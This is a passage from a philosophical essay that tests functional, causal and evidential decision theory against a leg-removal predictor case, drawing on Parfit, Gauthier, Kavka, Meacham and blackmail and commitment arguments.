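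The original case is decision-determined if we count an outcome as depending on the son's choice only when the choice causes it. The father has already acted, so every son who stays childless gets 100 and every son who has children gets 10, whatever theory he follows. But Heighn also counts subjunctive dependence. If an FDT follower's procedure had recommended having no children, his father's would have too. Staying childless then has different results for followers of different theories, so the case is not decision-determined.

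Schwarz had raised this problem in his referee's report. If outcomes depend on choices in the evidential sense, he argues, EDT will often do better than FDT in fair problems. If dependence is instead about what would happen if the agent acted differently, followers of CDT will call Newcomb's problem unfair, because the payoff also depends on a box's contents, which the agent can't control. Schwarz can find a reading of "fair" on which FDT does best in many fair problems, but he thinks it is peculiar and tailored to FDT.

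Procreation also threatens an infinite regress. A commenter on Schwarz's post asked why the father had children when they made him miserable. The father would have reasoned about his own father in the same way, and so on back to someone whose existence needs a different explanation. The leg-removal case gives Heighn everything Procreation\* was supposed to provide, without the line of ancestors.

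### Counting cutters and keepers

Even in a fair problem, the winner depends on how we measure success. Suppose there are two million sleepers, and that half of them would cut off their legs and half would keep them:

| | Cutters | Keepers |
|---|---|---|
| Sleepers | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Number who wake | 999,000 | 1,000 |
| Utility for each person who wakes | 60 | 100 |
| Total utility | 59,940,000 | 100,000 |
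| Average for all sleepers | 59.94 | 0.1 |
| Average for those who wake | 60 | 100 |

Cutters do better than keepers in total and on average across all sleepers, which is the ex ante sum again, but keepers do better on average among those who wake. Anyone who surveyed the people awake thirty years later would find every keeper better off than every cutter.

The survey leaves out 999,000 keepers who are still asleep. They never made a choice about their legs, so leaving them out is different from judging a dangerous operation only by its survivors, because the patients who died did have the operation. A defender of CDT can argue that a theory of choice should be judged only by the results for people who choose. Omnizoid compares people in this way when he points out that a follower of CDT who is lucky enough to exist gets an extra leg.

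In the creation version, the missing keepers never exist, so we can average over everyone only if we count merely possible people. Otherwise we have to choose between the total and the average for those who exist. Population ethicists have long disagreed about that choice, which affects whether many decent lives are better than a few excellent ones. It would be strange if a woman had to settle that dispute before deciding whether to cut off her own leg.

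Schwarz proposed a different measure in the comments on his post. He accepts that selfish followers of FDT often do better on average across a population, but he thinks a better test is how well people do across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems arose. If we put followers of each theory in front of a full transparent box, a blackmail letter and a saw, the followers of CDT do best each time. He admits that he can't prove his test is the better one. Like the tests he criticises, it is biased towards one theory. It holds fixed whatever the predictor has already done, which is exactly how CDT evaluates acts, so followers of CDT are almost bound to do best.

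He also considers an engineer who wants to build an agent that will get as much utility as possible over its lifetime. She would consider how the agent's disposition affects the problems it will meet, so if she expected a leg predictor, she would build a cutter. However, she would have no reason to ignore unfair demons. Suppose the agent might instead meet a demon who is as accurate as the leg predictor, wakes everyone except followers of FDT and asks for nothing in return. An agent that follows FDT can expect to be 59.84 better off with the leg predictor than an agent that follows CDT, but 99.8 worse off with the demon. FDT is the better design only if the leg predictor is more than about 1.7 times as likely as the demon. The engineer's choice therefore depends on how likely the agent is to meet each of them, whether or not they are fair.

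### Whether each theory wins by its own measure

Bentham's Bulldog thinks the argument from success begs the question. A defender of FDT can set aside the case of the torturing government by claiming only that FDT gets people the most utility that results from their decision algorithms. But followers of CDT can likewise claim that CDT gets the most utility causally, and followers of EDT can claim that EDT gets the most evidentially. The theories differ on which kind of utility matters, so getting the most of its own kind doesn't show that a theory is right.

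He also argues that EDT often does better than FDT on average. In the smoking lesion case, followers of EDT are less likely to smoke, so he expects them to be healthier. This doesn't follow. Suppose one person in ten has the lesion, whichever theory they follow. At the cancer rates given earlier, 99% with the lesion and 1% without it, 10.8% of each theory's followers will get cancer. The followers of EDT will be no healthier, though they will have given up the pleasure of smoking.

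Followers of EDT would be healthier only if people with the lesion were less likely to follow EDT. If we stipulate that they are, EDT's followers would do best on average. A defender of FDT would then have to reply that the average is misleading, because following EDT doesn't protect anyone from the lesion. That reply is reasonable, but it means she needs a better argument than a comparison of averages.

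Greene takes a better approach, treating thought experiments like drug trials. To find out what a drug does, a pharmacist varies the drug and controls for everything the drug doesn't affect. We can similarly ask what difference an act makes or what difference a decision theory makes, but these are separate experiments with separate results.

In the sleep version, we could run the first experiment by drawing lots among women who are already awake and holding the saw to decide who cuts. Those who keep their legs will be 40 better off than those who cut. The second experiment would start before the predictor acts. We would draw lots to give each sleeper a pill that makes her follow either FDT or CDT. If a million sleepers take each pill, about 999,000 of the FDT group and 1,000 of the CDT group will wake.

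A follower of CDT would predict the same numbers, because the pill causes a disposition, the predictor detects it, and this affects whether the sleeper wakes. Explaining the result doesn't require subjunctive dependence. So Bentham's Bulldog is wrong if he means that followers of FDT do better only by FDT's own measure. They also do better in an ordinary causal comparison of the theories. The same experiment gives the right result for the smoking lesion, since a pill that made people follow EDT wouldn't remove anyone's lesion.

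The experiment still needs a rule about demons, because a demon who tortures followers of FDT would torture everyone who took that pill. Greene excludes cases in which the payoffs depend on the theory itself, and compares them to a trial in which a placebo beats a flu treatment because someone poisoned everyone who got the treatment. Such a trial would not show how well the treatment works against flu.

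This approach treats the two versions of the leg-removal case differently. Greene starts the experiment at the point when someone can adopt a decision theory. If the prediction comes before the agent's birth, her theory can't affect it, and the experiment tests whatever produced her, which Greene calls an "agent generator". So the success of cutters in the creation version isn't evidence for FDT as a theory of rational choice. Heighn, who defends cutting in that version, can't use this argument and has to rely on subjunctive dependence.

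Even in the sleep version, the result depends on when the woman adopts her theory. Suppose she first reads about FDT ten years after waking and wonders whether to accept it. The predictor may have foreseen her conversion, but the conversion didn't cause her to wake. If we handed out the pills at that point, she would lose a leg by taking the FDT pill and gain nothing. On a causal comparison of theories, she does better to adopt CDT, although she would have done better to adopt FDT before she fell asleep.

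Greene thinks the dispute over Newcomb's problem is about whether to test acts or theories, and that rival definitions of expected utility are a distraction. If so, a critic of FDT can accept all the numbers from both experiments. She can agree that a sleeper should hope for the FDT pill and still deny that the woman who took it has any reason to pick up the saw thirty years later. To conclude from the pill's advantages that picking up the saw is rational, a defender of FDT needs the further premise that an act is rational if the most successful theory recommends it.

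## Rational acts and dispositions that pay

Heighn thinks a critic can't accept that the woman benefits from being a cutter and still reject the cutting, because "What kind of agent should I be?" and "What should I do?" are the same question. The only way to do something is to have a decision procedure that outputs it, and anyone with such a procedure is an agent who does that thing. So it is wise for the woman to cut if and only if she should be a cutter.

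The claim about procedures is hard to fault if "a cutter" just means someone who will cut. If a woman plans for thirty years to cut and then puts down the saw at the last minute, she was a keeper all along, and the predictor woke her by mistake. But this shows only that someone is a cutter exactly when she cuts. Heighn also needs the premise that when two things always occur together, one is worth choosing exactly when the other is.

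That premise is false as a general rule. Suppose a vaccine leaves a scar on everyone who takes it, and nothing else leaves such a scar. The people with the scar are exactly the people who are protected, but nobody would count the protection as an advantage of the scar.

Heighn could reply that a scar is only an effect of the vaccine, whereas the predictor looked at the output of the woman's procedure itself. If the two-runs reply is right, cutting gets credit for her waking just as the disposition does, and the argument works. But the argument then relies entirely on subjunctive dependence, and it gives someone who already doubted subjunctive dependence no new reason to believe in it.

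Omnizoid complains that Heighn asserts the link between act and agent "seemingly without argument". Omnizoid credits MacAskill with the view that FDT is fine as a theory of what type of agent to be but not as a theory of rationality. MacAskill's alternative applies CDT's test separately to acts, dispositions, rules and personalities. By that test, the woman has the best disposition, because it caused the predictor to wake her, but keeping her leg is still the best act.

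Philosophers argued about this long before FDT, mostly in discussions of promises and nuclear deterrence. Schwarz complained in his referee's report that Yudkowsky and Soares ignored two closely related theories, David Gauthier's and Justin Fisher's.

### Schelling's robber

The best-known case for separating acts from dispositions comes from *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit 1984), which borrows the idea from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to shoot the man's children one by one unless he opens his safe within five minutes. The police are fifteen minutes away. If the man hands over his gold, the robber may well kill the whole family, since they could describe the robber's car. If the man refuses, the robber may kill a child to prove he is serious.

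The man has a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time. He drinks some, and soon says that he loves his children and that the robber should therefore kill them. Threats and torture no longer work on him, and he is less likely to note the car's license plate number, so the robber has little reason to do anything but leave.

It was clearly rational for the man to take the drug. His behaviour afterwards is not rational, and he might hurt himself or his children, though the risk is small because he has no gun. Parfit calls this "rational irrationality". He uses it to reject the principle that it can't be irrational to act on a motive if it is rational to give yourself that motive and would be irrational to get rid of it. It would be irrational for the man to sober up while the robber is in the house, but the way he acts on the drug is still irrational.

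Parfit gives another example, without a drug. Kate is a writer whose strongest desire is for her books to be as good as possible. She often works until she is exhausted and depressed, which she thinks is bad for her and therefore irrational. But if she cared less about her books, her work would bore her and she would be worse off overall. She agrees that she could work less hard, but says she would do so only if her desire were much weaker. She thinks the desire is worth having even though it sometimes makes her act irrationally, and she denies that this makes her an irrational person.

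The woman with the saw could offer much the same defence as Kate. But that defence won't help Heighn, because Kate admits that the acts themselves are irrational.

### Gauthier's harvest

Gauthier defended the opposite view for some twenty years. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, explains that Gauthier's arguments rely on situations where intending to do something maximises an agent's expected utility but doing it does not.

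*Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) adapts an example from David Hume. A farmer's crops will be ripe next week and his neighbour's a week later. Both will do better if they harvest together, but his neighbour will help him only if she expects him to help her in return. He is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, he doesn't care about her, and he is a poor liar. Once she has helped him, helping her will take effort and gain him nothing.

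Suppose the farmer always does whatever will make his life go best from that moment on. He knows he won't help when her turn comes, so he can't sincerely assure her that he will. She knows this too, so they each harvest alone.

Gauthier concludes that the farmer has misunderstood his reasons. The best whole course of action he can choose is to give a sincere assurance and then honour it. Giving a sincere assurance and then breaking it would be even better, but he can't plan to do that, because the plan would make his assurance insincere.

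An opponent might say that the farmer's reasons change, so that the value of the whole plan matters most beforehand and the burden of helping matters most afterwards. Gauthier answers that the farmer would foresee this change, which would undermine the assurance. The opponent might instead say that harvesting alone is the best a rational person can do. But being rational doesn't limit what a person is able to do in the way that a lack of strength does. A rational person chooses among the acts open to her according to her reasons, and Gauthier finds it troubling that choosing well should leave her worse off by her own standards. He admits that his account can't remove this problem entirely, because people deliberate at different times and see their lives differently at each of them.

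This is perhaps the best argument for cutting that doesn't rely on algorithms, but it doesn't fit the leg-removal case very well. The farmer can't give a sincere assurance now, when it would be useful, because he expects that he won't help. The sleeper doesn't have to assure anyone. The predictor works out what she will do even if she has never thought about it, so her belief that cutting is irrational doesn't prevent her from taking any useful earlier step.

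### Ruinous threats

Parfit's main reply to Gauthier is about threats. Two men share a desert island, and neither can deceive the other. One has a bomb and has turned himself into someone who always carries out his threats, even when doing so is worse for him. By threatening to blow up the island, he makes the other man his slave. The slave frees himself by becoming someone who always ignores threats, since there is no point in threatening such a person. Then the bomber forgets this and threatens to kill them both unless he gets a coconut. The other man ignores the threat, the bomber carries it out, and both die.

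It was rational for the slave to change himself. Was it rational to die over a coconut? Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, reports that Gauthier once accepted that it was, but later weakened his principle. Parfit sets out three versions, labelled A, B and C. It is rational to act on a disposition:

- **A:** if you acquired it because you reasonably believed that doing so would make your life go better;
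- **B:** if you have reason to believe that acquiring it did make your life go better;
- **C:** if you have reason to believe that having it is making your life go better now.

Version A requires the man to keep the coconut and die. Version B seems not to require this, because he now knows that his new disposition was a disaster. But Parfit changes the story so that the man would have died some time ago without the disposition. Acquiring it has then made his life go better on the whole, so version B also requires him to keep the coconut and die, even if a rescue party has just landed and he will soon be free if he hands it over. Parfit asks why anyone should act on a fatal disposition merely because it once saved his life.

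Version C gives the sensible answer, but it does not help Gauthier. It allows the farmer to break his word once his own crops are harvested, because being trustworthy no longer benefits him.

We can apply the three versions to leg removal by supposing that the woman heard about the predictor before she fell asleep and trained herself to be a cutter. Under versions A and B, she should cut. The training raised her prospects from 0.1 to 59.94, and she knows it worked because she is awake. Under version C, she should keep her leg, because the disposition will do her no more good.

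Only version A implies that an agent in Bomb who has trained herself to take Left should burn. Someone who accepts version B can therefore cut off her leg without also having to burn to death for $100. Gauthier's 1994 position seems to have the same result. In a later paper, MacIntosh attributes to Gauthier the principle that it is never rational to act on an intention if you expect this to leave your life worse than if you had never formed it. This principle allows cutting, which leaves the woman with 60, because without the intention she would almost certainly have stayed asleep with 0. It rules out burning, which leaves the agent in Bomb much worse off than if she had always intended to pay.

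This is a principled way of separating the two cases, but it groups leg removal with Parfit's hitchhiker, so it won't satisfy anyone who wants the hitchhiker to pay and the woman to keep her leg. It also has to deal with the revised island story, which closely resembles leg removal. In both, the agent has already received a benefit larger than the harm he or she now faces, and accepting the harm will achieve nothing.

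The islander's case differs from the leg-removal case in one way. The islander might have done better with a disposition to ignore threats except when doing so would be fatal. Parfit has to assume, as Gauthier allows, that any such exception would have made the disposition less useful. The leg-removal case doesn't require this assumption, because a disposition to cut off your leg except on the one day when the question arises is just a disposition to keep it.

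### Whether a policy justifies the acts it leads to

Gauthier objected to accepting a policy while rejecting the acts it requires. If you agree that someone should adopt a policy of retaliating against attack, he argued, you can't consistently say that she shouldn't retaliate.

Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, replied that he could do so, because his two judgements are about different acts. Forming the intention today may be right because it will probably prevent an attack, even if retaliating tomorrow would be wrong because it would only do more damage. Parfit adds that such policies don't really require the acts, which are unwelcome side effects of the disposition that produces the benefit.

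In *Nuclear Intentions*, Dworkin (1985) sided with Gauthier in holding that carrying out a legitimate threat needs no separate justification.

Deterrence is an unusual case because, if all goes well, nobody has to retaliate, whereas cutters nearly always have to cut. Parfit also considers dispositions that nearly always lead to bad acts, and doesn't think it matters how reliably the acts follow. To show this, he revises the robber story. In the original, Gauthier could say that the man's crazy behaviour was useful because it convinced the robber. In the revised story, the robber sees the man take the drug and already knows what it does, so the behaviour has no use. The man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. On Gauthier's view this is rational, since it results from an advantageous disposition, and Parfit finds that very hard to believe.

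A defender of cutting could point out that the man is out of his mind, while the woman has thought carefully. That makes her look more reasonable, but the difference doesn't matter on Gauthier's view. If an act is rational whenever it comes from an advantageous disposition, then a woman who cuts off her leg because she picks options by alphabetical order is also acting rationally. Heighn has the same problem, because the alphabetical procedure also outputs "cut". To exclude this second woman, Gauthier and Heighn would have to appeal to good reasoning as well as good results.

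One might also argue that CDT itself endorses FDT here, since even a follower of CDT should hope for the FDT pill before she falls asleep. But Parfit reports an objection that the philosopher Shelly Kagan raised to a similar argument of Gauthier's. The two theories conflict, so if the endorsing theory is true, the theory it endorses must be false, and if the endorsing theory is false, its endorsement gives the other theory no support.

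Being rewarded for holding a belief does not make it true. Parfit imagines a demon who rewards people for believing that nobody acts rationally unless he is called Bertie and wearing a pink bow tie. It would be worth believing this if you could, but it would still be false.

### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983) separates the reward from the harmful act even more sharply. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting damage. A reliable brain scanner will check whether you have the intention, and if you do, the money will be in your account by ten tomorrow morning. You don't have to drink the toxin to keep the money.

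Most people would gladly be ill for a day for a million dollars. But by the afternoon you will already have the money or you won't, so drinking the toxin will only make you ill. You know this in advance, so you expect not to drink it and therefore can't intend to. The contract forbids tricks such as hiring a hypnotist or promising your fortune to a political party you hate if you fail to drink.

Kavka concludes that we can't form intentions at will, any more than we can believe whatever we like. An intention is a disposition to act that rests on reasons for acting, and here the million dollars gives you a reason to intend to drink but no reason to drink. His earlier article *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978) discussed a country that can prevent a nuclear attack only if it really intends to retaliate. That intention is conditional on being attacked. The toxin puzzle shows that the same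 difficulty can arise with an unconditional intention.

The billionaire rewards an intention, whereas the leg predictor rewards the act it predicts. Someone who sincerely intends at midnight to drink, and changes her mind at noon, keeps the million, and the scanner has made no mistake. But if someone sincerely intends to cut when she falls asleep and will lose her nerve thirty years later, the predictor will almost certainly leave her asleep. A sleeper who has never heard of decision theory but will be converted to FDT in the twenty-ninth year gets woken, even if she intended nothing beforehand.

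Here are the main cases side by side:

| Case | What brings the benefit | When it arrives | Does the harmful act follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schelling's robber | Being visibly irrational | While the drug works | Perhaps, but the benefit doesn't depend on it |
| Harvest | Giving a sincere assurance | When the neighbour helps | Yes, if the farmer keeps his word |
| Desert island | Being known to ignore threats | While the bomber remembers | Only if he makes a threat by mistake |
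| Toxin | Intending to drink at midnight | By ten the next morning | Not if she changes her mind |
| Leg removal | The forecast that she will cut | On waking, or on being created | Almost always |

In the first four cases, someone does something to get the benefit. The man drinks the drug, the farmer gives his word, the islander changes his character, and the would-be millionaire tries to form an intention. We can ask whether doing that was rational, and then whether that makes the harmful act rational too. Nobody in the leg-removal case does anything to get the benefit. In the sleep version, everyone falls asleep without warning, and the cutters are cutters only by luck. In the creation version, there is no earlier self who could have chosen to become one. Omnizoid draws a similar contrast with the hitchhiker, who can at least try to be rational before the rescue.

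A defender can still say, with Gauthier, that a disposition is rational if having it can be expected to be best for you, however you acquired it. But the defender can no longer argue, as would be most natural, that the act is rational because it came from a rational choice, since the woman made no such choice.

### Blackmail, and building in the right preferences

Defenders of FDT often prefer to talk about blackmail, where refusing to accept a small loss looks much less strange. In Schwarz's version, Stormy knows about an indiscretion of Donald's. If he refuses to pay and exposes her as a blackmailer, his secret also comes out and both of them suffer. Paying is better for him, and because Stormy knows this, she has reason to blackmail him. If she knew he would refuse, she would leave him alone.

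FDT recommends refusing to pay the blackmailer, which Schwarz calls insane. In his version of the case, paying $1 once would save you from ruin. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people's reactions, but not infallible, and you are rationally certain that you will never be in such a situation again. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay, because you can no longer avoid being blackmailed. He admits that he can't prove this from premises FDT's defenders would accept, and says they can't prove their view to him either.

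A LessWrong reader, quoted in the comments on Schwarz's post, replied that you shouldn't assume you are real, because you might be only a hypothetical version of yourself whose behaviour the blackmailer is considering. On this view, your decision to pay or refuse determines which you are. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical.

But Schwarz takes the underlying worry seriously. Situations like blackmail are common in real life and were common in our evolutionary history, so it would be surprising if evolution hadn't favoured people who refuse to give in. He answers that another way to produce such people is to change what they want. If Donald is so proud that he would rather ruin himself along with Stormy than pay her, then under CDT he should refuse, and Stormy can see this.

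Concern for others does something similar in the prisoner's dilemma. In Schwarz's version, a woman called Twinky and her clone each get 5 years if both confess and 1 year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets 10. A selfish follower of CDT confesses. But if Twinky minds her clone's years in prison as much as her own, she adds the two sentences together:

| | Clone stays silent | Clone confesses |
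|---|---|---|
| Twinky stays silent | 2 years in total | 10 years in total |
| Twinky confesses | 10 years in total | 10 years in total |

Staying silent is now never worse and sometimes much better, so CDT recommends it. For a world like ours, Schwarz would build an agent that follows CDT and cares what happens to others. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but this doesn't worry him, because such situations practically never arise.

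Different preferences could also make it rational to cut off your leg. Suppose the woman takes great pride in doing whatever a benefactor expected of her, and the pride she would get from cutting is worth *p*. Cutting is then worth 60 + *p*, and keeping the leg is worth 100. If *p* is more than 40, cutting is rational according to CDT, as well as EDT and FDT. The predictor can foresee this, so she wakes as reliably as any follower of FDT.

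This is no longer quite the same case, because cutting is the better outcome for this woman and the theories all recommend it. If the predictor insists on people who will cut *for no benefit*, it may not even wake her. If it only cares whether the leg comes off, she wakes and cuts, but she loses the leg for something she wants more, like someone who gives up a kidney for a cause she believes in.

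If what is good for a person can differ from what she most wants, she might still be harming herself. Self-harm could then be rational, but this would have nothing to do with predictors, since people often knowingly damage their health for things they care about.

Lewis raises a further difficulty in a footnote. To implant an intention in yourself, you would have to implant a desire that moves you to carry it out, and acting on that desire would then seem rational. He replies that if the new desire doesn't fit with the rest of what you want, acting on it is rational only in the minimal sense that it satisfies one desire, but it doesn't serve your desires as a whole.

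Kavka mentions people who take pride in never releasing themselves from a promise to themselves. If the woman has lived by that rule all her life, and promised herself before falling asleep that she would cut, she has a reason that fits the rest of her character. A craving for the saw planted by a hypnotist wouldn't give her such a reason, even if it were just as strong.

Pride also does Donald much more good, relative to the harm it risks, than a desire to cut off her leg would do her. Blackmailers avoid him, so he hardly ever has to act on his pride, and it is likely to be useful against all sorts of people who might threaten him. A desire to cut off your leg thirty years after waking is useful only if there is a leg predictor, and then you almost always have to act on it. So Schwarz's alternative explains how CDT can cope with the sort of threats people actually face, but it gives no reason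 to expect leg-cutting desires in a world like ours. His well-designed agent would therefore lack the desire and stay asleep.

### Acts, policies and commitments

Several people have suggested that the two sides are just answering different questions. A commenter on omnizoid's second reply proposes replacing the word "rational" with "useful". In those terms, CDT picks the most useful act in your situation, while FDT and its relatives pick something more like the act that the most generally useful algorithm would produce there. These acts can differ because a predictor may reward you for having an algorithm that sometimes does useless things.

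Another commenter, responding to the July 2026 proposal of pragmatic FDT, says that a policy of never paying ransom may be rational, and that paying may also be rational once someone has attacked you. A rational policy can lead to irrational decisions without contradiction, because a policy and a decision are different things. Lewis made the same reply to Gauthier.

The 2026 essay that described the debate over Bomb as an impasse proposes that we stop calling FDT a decision theory and rename the subject *commitment theory*, which it describes as the study of how to force our future selves to be irrational, rather than of which choices are rational. Everyone accepts that if you could bind yourself in advance to refuse a blackmailer, you should. The essay suggests going further and committing yourself now, once and for all, to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed yourself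 to. Someone who does this will behave just like a follower of FDT, but she doesn't have to claim that burning to death in Bomb is a rational choice. She can say instead that breaking her commitment would betray her past self.

Appealing to a commitment makes FDT's advice easier to understand, because a person who keeps a terrible promise to herself is more familiar than one who thinks she can influence a prediction made thirty years ago. But it also concedes most of omnizoid's argument. If the commitment forces the woman to be irrational, then cutting is irrational, and she is in the same position as Parfit's man with the drug.

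The essay's claim that the general commitment is tautologically good isn't quite right, because a commitment can only help you with predictions that nobody has made yet. A woman who makes the commitment ten years after waking will lose her leg and gain nothing, as will someone who converts to FDT that late. She would do better to make an exception for predictions already made.

The essay sets this problem aside for real people because nobody has been predicting them closely enough for it to matter. But in the leg-removal case, somebody has predicted the woman that closely. The defender could say that she should commit without exceptions because otherwise she would never have woken, but that would mean judging the commitment the way FDT judges acts, which the essay was trying to avoid.

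Separating the questions makes most sense when somebody is actually choosing a disposition. Omnizoid observes that FDT is popular among people who build AI, and suspects that they are answering a fundamentally different question from his. Schwarz's engineer asks such a question when she decides what kind of agent to build. She can prefer to build a cutter and still think that it will act irrationally when it picks up the saw.

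The woman has to decide whether to cut, not which disposition to have. If FDT is only a theory of policies or commitments, it doesn't conflict with a theory of acts on which she should keep her leg. Heighn can't accept this defence, because Heighn thinks FDT is a theory of what she should do. Gauthier once narrowed his claim in a similar way, suggesting that "rationality" was a technical term in his dispute with Parfit. Parfit replied that he had been asking what it is rational to do in the ordinary sense, and that Gauthier's view was trivial if he was merely giving the word a new meaning.

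## Whether one theory can be consistent and still recommend the harm

Suppose a follower of CDT or EDT hears about the leg predictor the night before everyone falls asleep. She will want to be someone who cuts, yet if she wakes, she will keep her leg thirty years later. A defender of FDT can call that inconsistent. A critic may suspect the opposite, that any theory recommending such a pointless injury must contradict itself somewhere. The word "consistent" covers at least three properties here:

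- A theory is **free of contradiction** if it never tells an agent both to do something and not to do it in the same situation.
- It is **steady** if its advice about a later choice is the same when she plans and when she acts, provided her tastes haven't changed. Decision theorists usually call this dynamic consistency.
- It is **self-recommending** if an agent who follows it wouldn't choose to replace it. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, takes this term from the philosopher Brian Skyrms.

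### A consistent theory that recommends cutting

Suppose a theory ranks whole policies by the agent's starting probabilities and recommends the best one. In the leg-removal case, it is free of contradiction because it gives each policy a single number, 59.94 for cutting and 0.1 for keeping, and picks the higher. Its recommendation is also stable, because waking up doesn't change the ranking. The woman gets the same answer whether she does the calculation before she falls asleep or later, with the saw in her hand.

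So a theory can have both properties and still recommend cutting. But having them is fairly weak support for a theory, since the rule of picking whichever option comes first in the alphabet has them too.

Meacham worked out a theory of this kind, which he calls **cohesive decision theory**. It uses *comprehensive strategies*, which assign an act to every decision problem an agent could face. The agent should do what the best strategy says, where

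value of a strategy = the sum, over all possible worlds, of (initial probability of the world given the strategy) × (initial utility of the world)

"Given the strategy" can be read evidentially or causally, so EDT and CDT each have a cohesive version. Neither version involves algorithms or requires supposing that a function has an output it doesn't have. So there is still a case for cutting even if FDT's suppositions don't make sense.

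To see where such a theory departs from ordinary planning, we can split the value of the woman's policy into two factors. Since never waking is worth 0,

value of a policy = (probability of waking, given the policy) × (value of the act, once awake)

The first factor is usually the same for every policy, and in those cases a theory that updates on evidence is also consistent. With the leg predictor, the factor is 0.999 for one policy and 0.001 for the other. CDT and EDT leave it out once she is awake, so their ranking of the policies reverses.

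Cohesive decision theory keeps the factor by holding fixed the starting probabilities and her preferences. The starting probabilities leave open whether she will wake, and her preferences don't change when she learns that she is awake or, in the creation version, that she exists. If she then stopped caring about the outcomes in which she never wakes or never exists, her preferences would have changed, and steadiness would no longer require her to stick to the plan.

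This gives a critic of cutting an awkward choice. If waking changes only what the woman knows, CDT and EDT are unsteady by the definition above, and the critic can't excuse this by saying that her values changed. If waking changes what she cares about, the unsteadiness is excusable. Meacham allows a similar excuse for theories that fail to recommend themselves. Someone who values the happiness of all sentient beings, but expects to care only about money later, has good reason to want her later self to follow a different rule.

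### The best plan and Guaranteed Payoffs

Suppose again that the woman hears about the predictor the night before. It will simulate her after she has made her plans, and she can't force herself to carry them out. Thirty years later, she is certain that she is awake and isn't the simulation.

1. Judged the night before, the best plan is to wake and cut.
2. Once awake, she is certain that cutting leaves her with 60 and keeping leaves her with 100.
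3. Guaranteed Payoffs therefore tells her to keep her leg.
4. To carry out the best plan, she has to cut.

A theory has to give up either Guaranteed Payoffs or the plan, because an agent can't follow both. The argument doesn't depend on how a theory calculates expected utility, so a new formula won't get around it. The coin bet forces the same choice with a dollar at stake.

A follower of CDT could object to the first step. If she knows she won't cut when the time comes, "wake and cut" isn't a plan she can adopt. She should choose only among the plans she would carry out. This is called *sophisticated choice*, and it makes her plan agree with her act. But it also lowers her prospects from 59.94 to 0.1, and it is open to Gauthier's reply about the harvest, that being rational doesn't make her unable to cut.

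The philosopher Edward McClennen took the opposite view in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). An agent who makes a **resolute choice** settles on a plan and later carries it out because she settled on it, even if she would by then prefer something else. Resolute choice requires giving up what McClennen calls *separability*. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) explains that a theory violates separability if its advice in a situation depends on which decisions the agent faced earlier or could have faced instead.

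Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, describes how a decision could have rational authority over what an agent later does. She remains in control when she acts on the decision, which doesn't set off a mechanism that takes over her body. But under Guaranteed Payoffs, a past decision has no authority of its own, so it can give her a reason to act only if she also values keeping to her plans.

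A more basic limitation of resolute choice in this case is that she needs to have made a plan. In the original sleep version she had no warning, so she never resolved to do anything about her leg. Meacham points out that cohesive decision theory, unlike the theories of McClennen, Gauthier and Michael Bratman, requires no willpower, foresight or earlier commitment. It recommends what she *would* have bound herself to do, so it recommends cutting whether or not she was warned, while resolute choice gives her a reason to cut only if she was warned.

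### When nobody was there to plan

In the creation version, there is no night before, so the woman never judged that cutting was best and then changed her mind. Throughout her life, CDT and EDT recommend keeping the leg, so the argument about the best plan doesn't apply to her.

Cohesive decision theory's recommendation depends on which probabilities count as her initial ones. Meacham considers using the first probabilities she actually had, but finds this arbitrary. He prefers "ur-priors", the probabilities she ought to have if she had no evidence. He also mentions using the initial probabilities of an ideal subject in her situation.

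When she forms her first actual probabilities, she already exists and can presumably be certain of it. If we use those probabilities, her existence has a probability of 1 under either policy, so keeping her leg is better, by 100 to 60. Meacham discusses a similar version of Newcomb's problem, in which an agent's initial probabilities already include what is in the boxes. A follower of EDT then takes both boxes, even if she can bind herself. Meacham doesn't count her small winnings against EDT, since she never expected to do better by taking only one box.

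Under her ur-priors, she has not yet learned that she exists. Cohesive EDT then puts her chance of existing at 99.9% if she is a cutter, and recommends cutting. Cohesive CDT still recommends keeping the leg, because the prediction was made before she existed and her strategy could not have caused it. Meacham makes the same point about a follower of CDT whose predictor acts before she is born.

| Theory | Sleep version, no warning | Sleep version, with a warning | Creation version |
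|---|---|---|---|
| CDT or EDT, with no means of binding | keep | keep | keep |
| Resolute choice | no plan to honour | cut | no plan to honour |
| Cohesive EDT, first actual probabilities | cut | cut | keep |
| Cohesive EDT, ur-priors | cut | cut | cut |
| Cohesive CDT, ur-priors | cut | cut | keep |

A defender of cutting in the creation version therefore needs more than the principle that people should stick to their plans. The defender has to explain why a woman should act on a ranking made from a point of view that neither she nor anyone else ever occupied. Consistency over time doesn't give her a good reason to, though perhaps something else does.

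### Binding oneself in advance

Suppose the woman with a warning also has a machine that she can lock around her leg before she falls asleep. It will take the leg off thirty years after she wakes, whatever she wants by then. Followers of CDT and EDT will both use it, because it raises their prospects from 0.1 to 59.94. They would give up anything worth less than 59.84 units to have it.

The two theories disagree if the predictor has already run its simulation that afternoon. CDT no longer recommends the machine, because locking it on can't change the simulation's result. EDT still does, because locking it on is strong evidence that her simulated self cut. Once she wakes, both theories recommend removing the machine if she can. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe the same pattern in Newcomb's problem. Before the predictor observes the agent, CDT recommends committing to take one box, and even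 paying for the commitment. If the boxes are transparent, EDT recommends the same until the agent sees what is inside.

She could also become someone who follows a different theory. On the night before, CDT and EDT both recommend doing so, so neither is self-recommending. The theory that ranks policies doesn't have this problem here, because the policy it recommends is at the top of its ranking. But it would have the problem in a case where a demon rewards people for abandoning it.

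A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Functional Decision Theory*, a post by Bentham's Bulldog, points out that deciding to follow FDT is itself a way of binding yourself. The commenter asks why, if this comparison of theories gives a follower of CDT that option, it rules out all the other ways of binding herself. I can't see a good answer. If a woman can convert to FDT before the simulation, she can bind herself, and then CDT gets her woken as reliably as FDT does. FDT's advantage is greatest for people who had no warning, and they had no chance to convert either.

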